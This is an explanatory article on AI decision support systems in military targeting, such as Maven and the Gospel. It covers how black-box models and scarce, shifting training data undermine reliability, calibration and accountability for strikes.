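# Black-box models and scarce training data in military decision support, and what they mean for accountability

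## What do AI decision support systems do in targeting and intelligence?

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give military decision-makers assessments or recommendations, leaving the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use these systems to find vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images, to rank people and places based on records about them, and to search and summarise intelligence reports. The United States relied on the Maven Smart System in its 2026 air campaign against Iran. Israel has used several such systems in Gaza, and Ukraine has used several against Russia.

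Many of the models in these systems are black boxes, meaning people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the model gets from one to the other. Developers also trained or tested many of them on few examples of what soldiers want them to recognise. When a recommendation is wrong and people die, both problems make it harder to establish what happened and who should be held accountable.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

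Computers helped officers make decisions long before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A person wrote the rule this program follows, and anyone can check it. Newer systems instead follow rules that a learning procedure extracted from data.

AI decision support systems differ from autonomous weapons, though both may contain the same kind of model. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the system itself carries out the attack. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input, so if it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops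 it. The same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision support system therefore depends heavily on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

Whether a system counts as decision support can depend on its setting. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the label describes how the system is used rather than its hardware.

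### The targeting cycle

US joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Staffs loop back through them and often work on several at once.

1. The commander sets the objectives and the desired end state. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support here more an aspiration than a practice, although wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.
2. Analysts develop targets: they identify candidates, vet and validate them, and put them in order of priority. AI enters here in force. Software flags objects in imagery, or marks a person whose pattern of daily life resembles that of known suspects.
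3. Planners analyse capabilities, which means comparing weapons and estimating what each would do to the target and to civilians nearby. Software can suggest munitions and map the surrounding infrastructure.
4. The commander assigns forces. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target.
5. Units carry out the mission. AI can keep a target's location up to date; an Israeli system called Where's Daddy? reportedly uses mobile-phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.
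6. Staff assess the result. Maven can process damage reports and generate a new target list within minutes, according to Klare, which returns the staff to phase 2.

Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. A model that only sorts intelligence can therefore influence a strike several steps later, and the officer who approves the strike may know nothing about the sorting.

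### Components, inputs and outputs

Large systems combine several kinds of model. An image detector draws boxes around objects in a photograph or video frame and gives each a label and a score. Other components link records about the same person or place (call data, locations, contacts, earlier reports) and return a score or a ranking. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program, for example, reportedly collected metadata from Pakistan's mobile network and scored people by how closely their travel and calls matched those of couriers for terrorist organisations. Israel's Lavender similarly scores residents of Gaza.

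Language models take text and return text, so an analyst can ask one to summarise a hundred reports or list every radar site they mention. The model predicts a likely sequence of words, so it will be right most of the time and wrong some of the time, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays a single interview with an official about tools built by US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. One tool, built inside Maven, summarised State Department cables on matters such as overflight restrictions. The official said another condensed the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, which had taken four to five people hours to do, but the article gives only the official's word for this saving.

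A hypothetical machine-learning detector gives each vehicle in a drone image a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for vehicles that look more like missile launchers. Its training data are images in which people have labeled each vehicle as a launcher or something else. The model calculates scores from pixel values using parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, a program compares each score with the human label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over the whole collection many times. The developers then fix the parameters and run the model on new images.

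Someone must choose a threshold, the score at or above which the detector flags a vehicle with a box on the analyst's screen. Suppose the detector processes images of ten vehicles. Five are launchers, with scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.38, and five are civilian lorries, with scores of 0.78, 0.55, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. A flagged lorry is a false positive, and an unflagged launcher is a false negative.

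| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged (false positives) | Launchers missed (false negatives) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold separates the launchers from the lorries, because one lorry scores higher than two of the launchers. Raising the threshold flags fewer lorries but misses more launchers. With the parameters fixed, the user has to choose which mistake they would rather make, and that is a judgement about risk to civilians and to one's own forces. But an officer looking at six boxes on a screen may not know what the threshold was or who chose it. A score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if scores of 0.9 have turned out right about nine times in ten.

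### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video from the Middle East, which people had until then done by watching the footage. By 2019 the Pentagon had more than four million hours of this video. Thousands of people helped label and prepare the training data, and by the end of 2017 the first detectors were supporting intelligence units in operations against the Islamic State. Google took part until 2018, when its employees protested and the company decided not to renew its contract.

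Besides detecting objects in video, the Maven Smart System now merges inputs such as satellite and drone imagery, infrared and radar data, intercepted communications and intelligence reports into one picture of the battlefield. The US government owns the platform, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, develops it. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an interface in which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Users can list targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by importance. The system also proposes courses of action, with a direction of attack and a munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders previously had to consult.

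Maven's user base has grown fast. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened access to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO bought a version in 2025 for its military headquarters in Europe and has since declared it fully operational. Germany and France have not adopted the system for their own forces. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*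 describes the head of Germany's cyber command as unwilling to give a private company's employees access to a national military database.

The language models inside Maven have changed during its use in war. In late 2024 the system added Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic later insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon refused, demanded availability for "all lawful purposes", and designated the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all Maven work had moved to other suppliers months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his statement that users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said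 the models suited different missions but did not say which model handles which task. Anyone reconstructing a recommendation from the early weeks of the Iran war would first have to find out which model was running that day.

### The Gospel

The Israeli military's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In 2021, Israeli newspapers named it as one of three AI systems the military had used in the fighting in Gaza that May. It drew far wider attention after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed. Outsiders know little about its inputs or methods. Nadibaidze and colleagues think its training data probably included surveillance data gathered in Gaza over decades, but they warn that they could not verify the accounts they draw on.

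Those accounts disagree about what people do with the output. The Israeli military says that rapid, automatic extraction of intelligence produces suggestions for a researcher, and that operational and legal teams then examine each one. Sources who spoke to the magazine +972 described personnel working through a checklist under pressure to produce. "There is no time to delve deep into the target," one of them said. Both accounts could be true of different units or months, and neither side has published records that would resolve the disagreement.

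The best-known figure for the Gospel's effect comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. Later that year, he told the Israeli news site Ynet that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-driven targeting machinery produced 100 a day once it was switched on in May 2021. Press reports have linked the claim to the Gospel. In December 2022 he had given a lower figure, saying that the military now identified as many targets in a month as it once did in a year. That is a twelvefold increase, whereas 100 a day, sustained for a year, would be a 730-fold increase. The claims need not conflict, since the larger figure describes a short burst of fighting in one territory. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

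The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 Gaza war, or about 430 a day. An Israeli colonel told *The Jerusalem Post* that AI had for the first time let the military assemble new targets faster than it could attack them. Finding targets then no longer limits the pace of a campaign, but the time needed to check them may.

### The military case

Armed forces collect more data than their analysts can examine. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed over 50,000 video streams from the front each month, and US officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. Without software, most of this material would go unexamined, including evidence that a target is a mistake.

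Commanders stress speed more than any other advantage. A mobile launcher may be gone before a manual search finds it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. US officials credit Maven with helping to strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, roughly one every three minutes, and 13,000 in 38 days. Chatham House cautioned a month into the war that the extent of Maven's use remained unclear, and the totals do not separate targets that software found from those already on a list.

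One argument for these systems is that better information should make targeting more precise, with fewer wrong targets and fewer dead civilians. This is plausible because a system can improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure and no-strike zones, and by tracking a person's location up to the moment of attack. Israeli pro-government reporting in 2021 credited AI with reducing civilian deaths and shortening the fighting. Testing that claim would require comparing civilian harm per strike with and without the software, for similar targets in similar places. Much also depends on whether staff use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

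### Accountability

Whoever approves a strike may later have to account for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the definition of accountability that much of the literature uses. It is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior officer, a court martial or a parliament. US Senate Democrats acted as a forum when they asked whether AI had helped select targets in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

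A person has to be the accountable actor, since software has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose. An officer who relied on a high score can tell a forum that the score was high. The officer also needs some access to how the model reached the score to explain why it was high, and evidence that such scores had proved right in similar conditions to justify relying on it.

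## What makes these systems opaque, and to whom?

Opacity depends on the observer, so software that its engineers understand easily may be opaque to the officer who uses it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a model computes and how people reason. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, applies these categories to targeting software and expects military systems to have all three kinds of opacity.

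Secrecy is the easiest source of opacity to recognise. Israel has not published what data the Gospel uses, and companies that sell software to armed forces guard their methods from competitors. Some of this secrecy has a good military reason, since, as Marijan (2025) points out in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, disclosing how a system works could show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with it. However, an inspector can be given a security clearance and the files, which ends the secrecy for that person.

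A system's files will not help an inspector who cannot understand them. An officer could have a detector's complete documentation and still not know what a threshold is. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, cites interviews by the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created. Numerous officials of varying seniority freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. The commission closed in 2021, so officials may know more now. Training or a good technical adviser can reduce this kind of opacity.

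Neither a security clearance nor a computer science degree removes the mismatch, which also affects the engineers who built the model. Sullivan considers it the greatest challenge of the three.

### An image in a neural network

Most recent advances in AI rely on neural networks. A very small one could serve as the launcher detector from the previous section. Its input would be a black-and-white image of one vehicle, 64 pixels by 64, which the computer would store as 4,096 numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

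1. The first layer has 32 filters. Each filter is a 3-by-3 grid of weights that the computer slides across the image. At every position it multiplies nine pixel values by the nine weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose each row of one filter holds the weights −1, 0 and 1, and the constant is zero. On a patch where each row of pixels reads 10, 10, 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. On a uniformly grey patch it is 0. This filter therefore marks places where dark turns to bright from left to right, such as the side of a vehicle against sand.
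2. The second layer has 64 filters, which work on the 32 maps from the first layer instead of the pixels. Each needs 9 × 32 = 288 weights. Some of these filters may respond to corners or curves, and others to mixtures of edges that have no name.
3. The third layer has 128 filters with 576 weights each. The computer averages each of the resulting 128 maps into a single number.
4. The computer multiplies these 128 numbers by 128 final weights and adds everything up with a last constant. It converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 2.3 gives a score of 0.91.

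This network has 92,801 parameters and needs about 379 million multiplications to score one image. Some networks in practical use have billions of parameters.

Suppose an analyst asks why the vehicle scored 0.91. An engineer can print every parameter and intermediate result, and might find that the 47th of the 128 numbers contributed 1.4 to the total of 2.3. That 47th number is an average over 4,096 positions, and at each position the computer added up 576 products. The numbers in those products came from sums of 288 further products, which came in turn from the pixels. No line of the printout corresponds to a wheel or a launch tube. The engineer could search for images that make the 47th number large, and might find rows of wheels, long shadows and ploughed fields.

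Training is likely to mix cues from a launcher with cues from its surroundings, because it adjusts the model's weights only to reduce errors on the labelled images. If most launchers in those images stood on dirt tracks, weights that respond to dirt tracks would also reduce errors. An analyst cannot tell from the weights whether the model's score depends on the launcher or on the ground beneath it.

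How much a feature contributes can also depend on which other features are present. Suppose a value inside the network is 1 when an image contains both a row of wheels and a long shadow, and 0 otherwise. Adding the wheels raises the value from 0 to 1 if the shadow is present but changes nothing if it is absent, so the wheels have no single contribution. Methods that try to explain outputs therefore have to adopt a convention for dividing the credit among features.

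Sullivan argues that the number of operations makes it "functionally impossible" to trace a prediction back to the data, and that a person couldn't make sense of the trace. The second point is stronger, because a computer can easily log 379 million multiplications, but the log contains no claim about the vehicle that an analyst could compare with another photograph or a report from the ground.

### A decision tree for the same task

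A decision tree is an interpretable model that sorts cases with a series of questions. A short one could also classify vehicles as launchers:

- Is the vehicle longer than 11 metres? If not, it is not a launcher.
- If it is, does it have at least four axles? If not, it is not a launcher.
- If it does, does it carry a tube at least half as long as the vehicle? If so, it is a launcher, and otherwise it is not.

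Suppose this tree classifies a lorry as a launcher because it is 13 metres long, has five axles and carries a tube. The analyst can check each of these facts, and may recognise the tube as a section of water pipe. The analyst then knows why the tree was wrong, and that it will be wrong about other lorries carrying pipes. If the neural network had flagged the lorry, an analyst who spotted the pipe would also reject the target, but would not know whether the pipe had caused the high score, and so could not tell which other lorries the network might misclassify.

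The tree's obvious weakness is that somebody has to measure the vehicle and count its axles. If an analyst does this by hand, the software saves little time. If a neural network does it, the way it produces the measurements is opaque, although an analyst can at least check the axle count against the photograph. A camouflage net over a launcher might make the tree completely useless, while a network could still find some useful pattern in the pixels.

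### Chains of tools

In a large targeting system, one model's output becomes the next model's input. In the previous section's example, a civilian lorry was flagged as a launcher because its score of 0.55 exceeded the threshold of 0.5.

1. The detector's output is the label "launcher" with a place and time. The score of 0.55 goes no further.
2. A linking tool matches the location to a farm and adds the sighting to the farm's file. The file already contains an informant's report that fighters use the barn. The report is six years old.
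3. A ranking tool combines the entries in the file into a priority score of 0.88.
4. A language model condenses the file into a sentence for the commander: the farm is a probable launch site, with a launcher present and reported use by fighters.

The commander reads a fluent sentence beside a high score. The sentence leaves out the detector's doubtful result, the age of the report, and the fact that the report came from one informant. Apart from the detector's one mistake, none of the tools malfunctioned. The farm example is hypothetical, and armed forces publish very little about how their own tools pass records along.

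Errors also accumulate. If each of four steps is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). In practice the errors are often connected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns of "cascading errors" that carry through all later functions, in observations published with *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. A chain can also make one piece of evidence look like two. If the ranking tool and a separate phone-tracking tool both use the lorry sighting, their agreement is not corroboration, but a commander who sees only the two outputs may think it is.

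People used to take part in each of these steps and could ask one another where a claim came from. Holland Michel argues that merging the steps can leave the user to judge only whether to rely on the system. That judgement gets harder as the system absorbs more steps.

He adds that machine-learning systems may give different outputs for the same input, since their models include elements of randomness. This doesn't apply to a detector like the one above, which has fixed parameters and gives the same image the same score every time. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an investigator who asks the same model the same question may get a different summary from the one the commander read.

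### Hidden weights and unknown data

A commander may not know what data a model had or how it weighed that data. Sullivan mentions both problems when he explains why verifying a target is difficult, but they need different remedies.

The commander in the farm example did not know that the informant's report was six years old. Displaying the date and source of every record would have shown this, even with a neural network doing the ranking. Such traceability requires good record-keeping rather than any advance in AI. Replacing the ranking tool with a simple decision tree would not have helped, because a tree can also use old records. Even with dates and sources displayed, the commander could not have told whether the old report had raised the farm's score from 0.3 to 0.88 or had hardly affected it.

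The training data are a separate problem, because a list of the records behind one recommendation does not include the examples that set the model's parameters. According to Deeks, government lawyers will find it hard to trace what data the government's own scientists used for training, and harder to trace what a contractor used. The lawyers may therefore be unable to tell whether an agency collected some of the data without a legally required warrant. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of Deeks's book, quotes her warning that companies could be "careless or untruthful" about their training data.

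### Who needs to understand what

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which means that a military's own operators understand a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. She finds armed forces much more willing to promise the internal kind. She also asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. What people need to understand depends on what they have to decide. A commander approving a strike surely does not need that detail, because seeing 92,801 parameters would not help, whereas knowing the age of the evidence would.

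| Person | What they have to decide | What they need to understand | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Whether to pass on an output or reject it | What the score means, who set the threshold, what data the tool had in this case, when it tends to fail | Lack of technical knowledge, mismatch |
| Commander | Whether to approve the strike | The evidence for this target, its age and source, how often the tool is right in similar conditions | Details lost in the chain, mismatch |
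| Legal adviser | Whether the strike, and this use of the tool, are lawful | What factors affect the output, where the data came from | Contractors' secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, mismatch |
| Tester | Whether the tool is good enough to use | Training and test data, model version, error rates in different conditions | Contractors' secrecy, mismatch |
| Investigator | What went wrong, and whose conduct contributed | Model version, inputs, outputs and human actions on the day | Missing records, classification |
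| Legislature | Whether to fund, restrict or investigate the programme | Where the armed forces use AI, how often it fails, who approved it | Classification, lack of technical knowledge |
| People harmed | Whether and from whom to seek redress | Whether AI played a part, what evidence led to the attack, who approved it | Classification |

Operators and testers with full access to the system still face the mismatch between how the model computes and how people reason. Legislators and the people harmed may not even learn that a model was involved, because that information is classified. Classification can hide a simple decision tree from a family that lost its home in a strike as completely as it hides a neural network.

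### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) takes its title from the use of opaque AI models inside secretive national security institutions. The outer box is the institutions' secrecy, which already keeps the public, and often Congress, from seeing what officials do and why. The models are boxes inside it, so even officials with access to a secret decision may not fully understand what it was based on.

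Some government officials can see more of what is inside the outer box than others, and very few can see everything. In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast interview about the book, Deeks gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who has clearance for a case about nuclear secrets but not for a counter-terrorism operation abroad.

Deeks worries that government secrecy and opaque algorithms together weaken the people who are supposed to check the executive. An agency lawyer can ask a human policymaker what factors went into a judgement, but will find it harder to learn which factors an algorithm used. Influence then moves to the engineers who choose what outcomes the model should prioritise, and they may have no training in law or policy. Patel notes that Congress may not even know what to investigate, because legislators may not know why an AI-powered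 weapon failed or whether officials used AI to produce a key intelligence report. Contractors add another layer of opacity because the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to them. Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability" because secrecy already makes it hard to find out which agency carried out a strike, and a long chain of developers and users makes it hard to say who caused an algorithmic error.

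In one of Deeks's examples, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. The example involves no neural network, but Deeks expects neural networks to make such errors common. The case shows that secrecy and technical complexity are enough to mislead a court, but not how much worse an opaque model would make the problem.

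Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, questioned how new the problem is. He asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. Courts and legislators have long had to accept methods they could not examine. But his question assumes accuracy, and the outer box prevents most people from checking that assumption. Older techniques also differed from AI in that someone inside the agency could usually explain how they worked.

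Better explanations of model outputs would make the models less opaque but would not reduce the secrecy around their use, and Deeks accepts that many of her concerns would remain. To reduce that secrecy, she proposes that Congress require reports on high-risk AI, similar to existing reports on covert action. Patel thinks this would be an improvement but doubts that covert action reporting is a suitable template. Covert actions are separate events that an agency can report one by one, whereas a decision support system may run around the clock. Congress would have to specify which of the many decisions the system influences are worth reporting.

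### Are human analysts any less opaque?

Human analysts, like opaque AI systems, cannot describe the internal processes that produced their judgments. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that "humans are fundamentally opaque" and that people trust one another anyway. He compares AI systems to working dogs, whose handlers rely on training and long familiarity. He argues that an opaque system would deserve trust in its capability and reliability if it always worked as intended in tests under many conditions. Rozenshtein similarly says in his interview with Deeks that people often give false reasons for what they did, sometimes without knowing the reasons are false.

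When deciding whether to rely on a source at all, a commander can judge a tool much like a human analyst. Commanders trust an experienced analyst mainly because the analyst has been right before, and they can trust a tool for the same reason if someone has recorded its past accuracy. The tool is easier to examine in one respect, because an engineer can run a stored model many times on slightly altered versions of an image and record how the score changes, which nobody can do with an analyst's memory of a past decision.

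The comparison between human and machine opacity fails when someone wants to challenge a particular judgement. Deeks told Rozenshtein that Congress can summon the treasury secretary, ask more questions if the answers seem unreasonable, and try to work towards the truth. She said this would "maybe" be harder with a machine, and language models do reply to follow-up questions. But such a reply need not describe the calculation that produced the earlier output. An analyst's stated reason may also be a rationalisation, but it is usually a claim about the world, such as "the tube is too long for a water pipe", which a colleague can check whether or not it was the analyst's real reason.

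A flaw in a model that many Maven users share could also produce the same mistake at several commands at once, whereas one analyst's bad habit affects only the cases that analyst handles, and a colleague with different habits may catch the mistake.

Wood himself regards black boxes as especially problematic in the military, because officers need to follow the chain of decisions during an operation and when they review it afterwards. His comparison with dogs also depends on the handler getting to know one animal over time. When the Pentagon replaced the language models inside Maven, operators who had learned when to distrust the old models had to learn this again for the new ones.

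## Why is military training data scarce, and what does that do to reliability?

Data scarcity is a shortage of relevant, correctly labelled examples for training or testing a model. An armed force can face this shortage even with an enormous archive of sensor data, because most footage has no labels and shows nothing of interest. Ukraine had collected millions of hours of drone video by January 2026, according to The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*. The labelled collection that Ukraine's defence ministry has since opened to developers holds about 5 million frames, equivalent to about 56 hours of video at 25 frames a second.

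Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so nobody would want to label them all. But a detector like the one described earlier learns what a launcher looks like only from the labelled frames.

### Why useful examples are few

Pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. A carmaker can collect more pedestrian pictures by driving a camera around a city. Military archives also reflect what earlier operations needed, so an air force may have many overhead images but few from other angles. Some of the events that intelligence analysts most want to predict, such as invasions, have only a handful of comparable historical cases.

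Labelling military images is slow. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. At a minute per image, that is 167 hours of work. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* reports that 150,000 images had been labelled by hand by December 2017, enough for 15 algorithms at 10,000 images each. Unlike labelling everyday photographs, telling a launcher from a tanker lorry in an infrared image takes training, and the people with that training are often the analysts whose time the software is supposed to save.

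Developers may also never receive data that a military unit holds. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The navy resisted at first but eventually supplied the data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, buoys, destroyers and fishing boats. Classification can also block access, because the contractor building the detector, or an ally, may not be allowed to view an image that reveals how much a satellite can see.

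An enemy can make old training examples useless by buying new vehicles, draping nets over them or putting out decoys. Combat damage can do the same. Maven's algorithms, for example, struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

Strikes can provide new training examples, but only if someone finds out what the weapon hit. Testers score a model against ground truth, meaning independently established fact, which for a strike would have to come from a site visit or reliable witnesses. Suppose a unit strikes 100 vehicles that a detector flagged as launchers, and 30 of them were lorries. If staff watch the drone video and record 100 destroyed launchers, the detector's recorded accuracy is 100 percent instead of 70. If developers add those records to the training data, they train the next version to repeat the 30 mistakes. The records also omit any launchers that the detector missed,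 since nobody struck them.

### Training on few examples

The small network described in the previous section has 92,801 parameters. Suppose its developers have 40 photographs of launchers, all showing the same two vehicles at a test range. Training could adjust the parameters to fit a dent in one vehicle or the shadow of a nearby hangar. This is called overfitting. The model fits accidental features of its training examples, so it makes few errors on those examples but many on new ones.

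Developers usually guard against overfitting by holding back some labelled images and testing the model on them. The test images have to be independent of the training images. If frames from one video end up in both sets, the model can score well by recognising the video.

Held-back tests can also miss underspecification, which means that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In the earlier example, suppose every launcher is on a dirt track and every lorry is on tarmac. One network might rely on the launch tube and another on the track. Both would get every held-back image right, so the developers couldn't tell from the test scores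 which network they had. In the field, the network that relied on the track would miss a launcher parked on a motorway and flag a lorry on a farm road.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large standard collection of everyday photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting parameters. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and trained 30 versions of it on ImageNet. They then tested all the networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

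| Measurement | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the standard test | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| How often two copies disagreed on standard images of ObjectNet's categories | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| How often two copies disagreed on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

On ObjectNet, disagreement between copies roughly doubled for ResNet-50 and nearly tripled for BiT. Some of this is less worrying than it looks, because with so many categories, two copies can both be wrong and still disagree. The results on deliberately degraded images are more worrying. When the researchers pixelated the standard photographs, the spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large as on the clean versions. A copy's accuracy on clean images barely predicted its accuracy on degraded ones, so choosing the copy with the best test score would not have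 found the most robust one.

These networks had far more training images than any detector of a rare missile is likely to have. A smaller training set rules out fewer possible models, so scarcity should make underspecification worse, although this experiment did not vary the amount of data.

Developers can use the disagreement by training several copies and sending an image to an analyst when the copies give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging the outputs of many copies has worked well for detecting unfamiliar inputs and lowering the stated confidence on them. Using several copies takes more computing time but needs no extra labels. It can't catch a mistake that all the copies make, which is likely if the dirt track is easier to learn than the tube.

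### What a clean test shows

Scarce data also limits testing. Suppose a tester shows the detector 20 launchers and it finds all 20. The detector may still miss some launchers in the field, and the tester wants to know how high the true miss rate, p, could be.

1. The chance that the detector finds any one launcher is 1 − p.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance that it finds all n launchers is (1 − p)ⁿ.
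3. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 20, this is 0.139, or about 14 percent.

The 14 percent figure is a 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate. If the detector missed more than 14 percent of launchers, fewer than one test in 20 would produce so few misses. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the miss rate is below 14 percent, because that probability depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

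For larger tests, a shortcut is to approximate the bound as 3/n. Taking logarithms in step 3 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Independent trials without an error | Highest error rate the test leaves open (95% upper bound) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

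One miss in 20 trials would raise the bound from 14 percent to 22 percent. The tester needs to try the detector on 299 launchers without a miss to support a claim that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. An intelligence service may not have pictures of that many launchers.

The formula also makes assumptions that most military tests cannot meet. Twenty frames of one launcher from a single flight are closer to one trial than to 20. The results also apply only to conditions like those in the test. If a detector finds all 200 launchers in a test but only ten of them stood in snow, the bound is 1.5 percent for the full set and 26 percent for snow alone. And since the trials used only launchers, they do not measure how often the detector flags a lorry. Measuring that requires a separate test with lorries, buses, farm machinery and anything else that might be on the road.

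### Wrong with high confidence

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A standard example is an Air Force test that Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) described, relaying Defense One's account. An experimental program had performed well under ideal conditions, when a sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but its confidence was 90 percent.

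Simpson found the program's confidence more worrying than its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This program was poorly calibrated. An officer who relied on its stated confidence would expect ten mistakes in 100 detections, but 75 would be wrong.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which change caused the poor result. He gave only round figures, and Defense One does not report how many images they are based on. Simpson was describing a test of an experimental program, although Military Times has since written that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions".

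A network can be this overconfident because of how it computes its score. The small detector's formula converts its total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 for any image, even one unlike anything in the training data. Training pushes the scores of labelled launchers towards 1 and those of labelled lorries towards 0, but it does not directly limit the score of an unfamiliar image.

Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing z by a constant before converting it to a score. They choose the constant that makes the scores match the results on held-back images. With a constant of 2, a z of 2.3 gives a score of 0.76 instead of 0.91. The correction doesn't change how the vehicles rank by score, so it doesn't help the detector tell launchers from lorries. It also requires labelled examples from the conditions of use. If there are only 20 detections with a score of 0.9 and 18 turn out to be right,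 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

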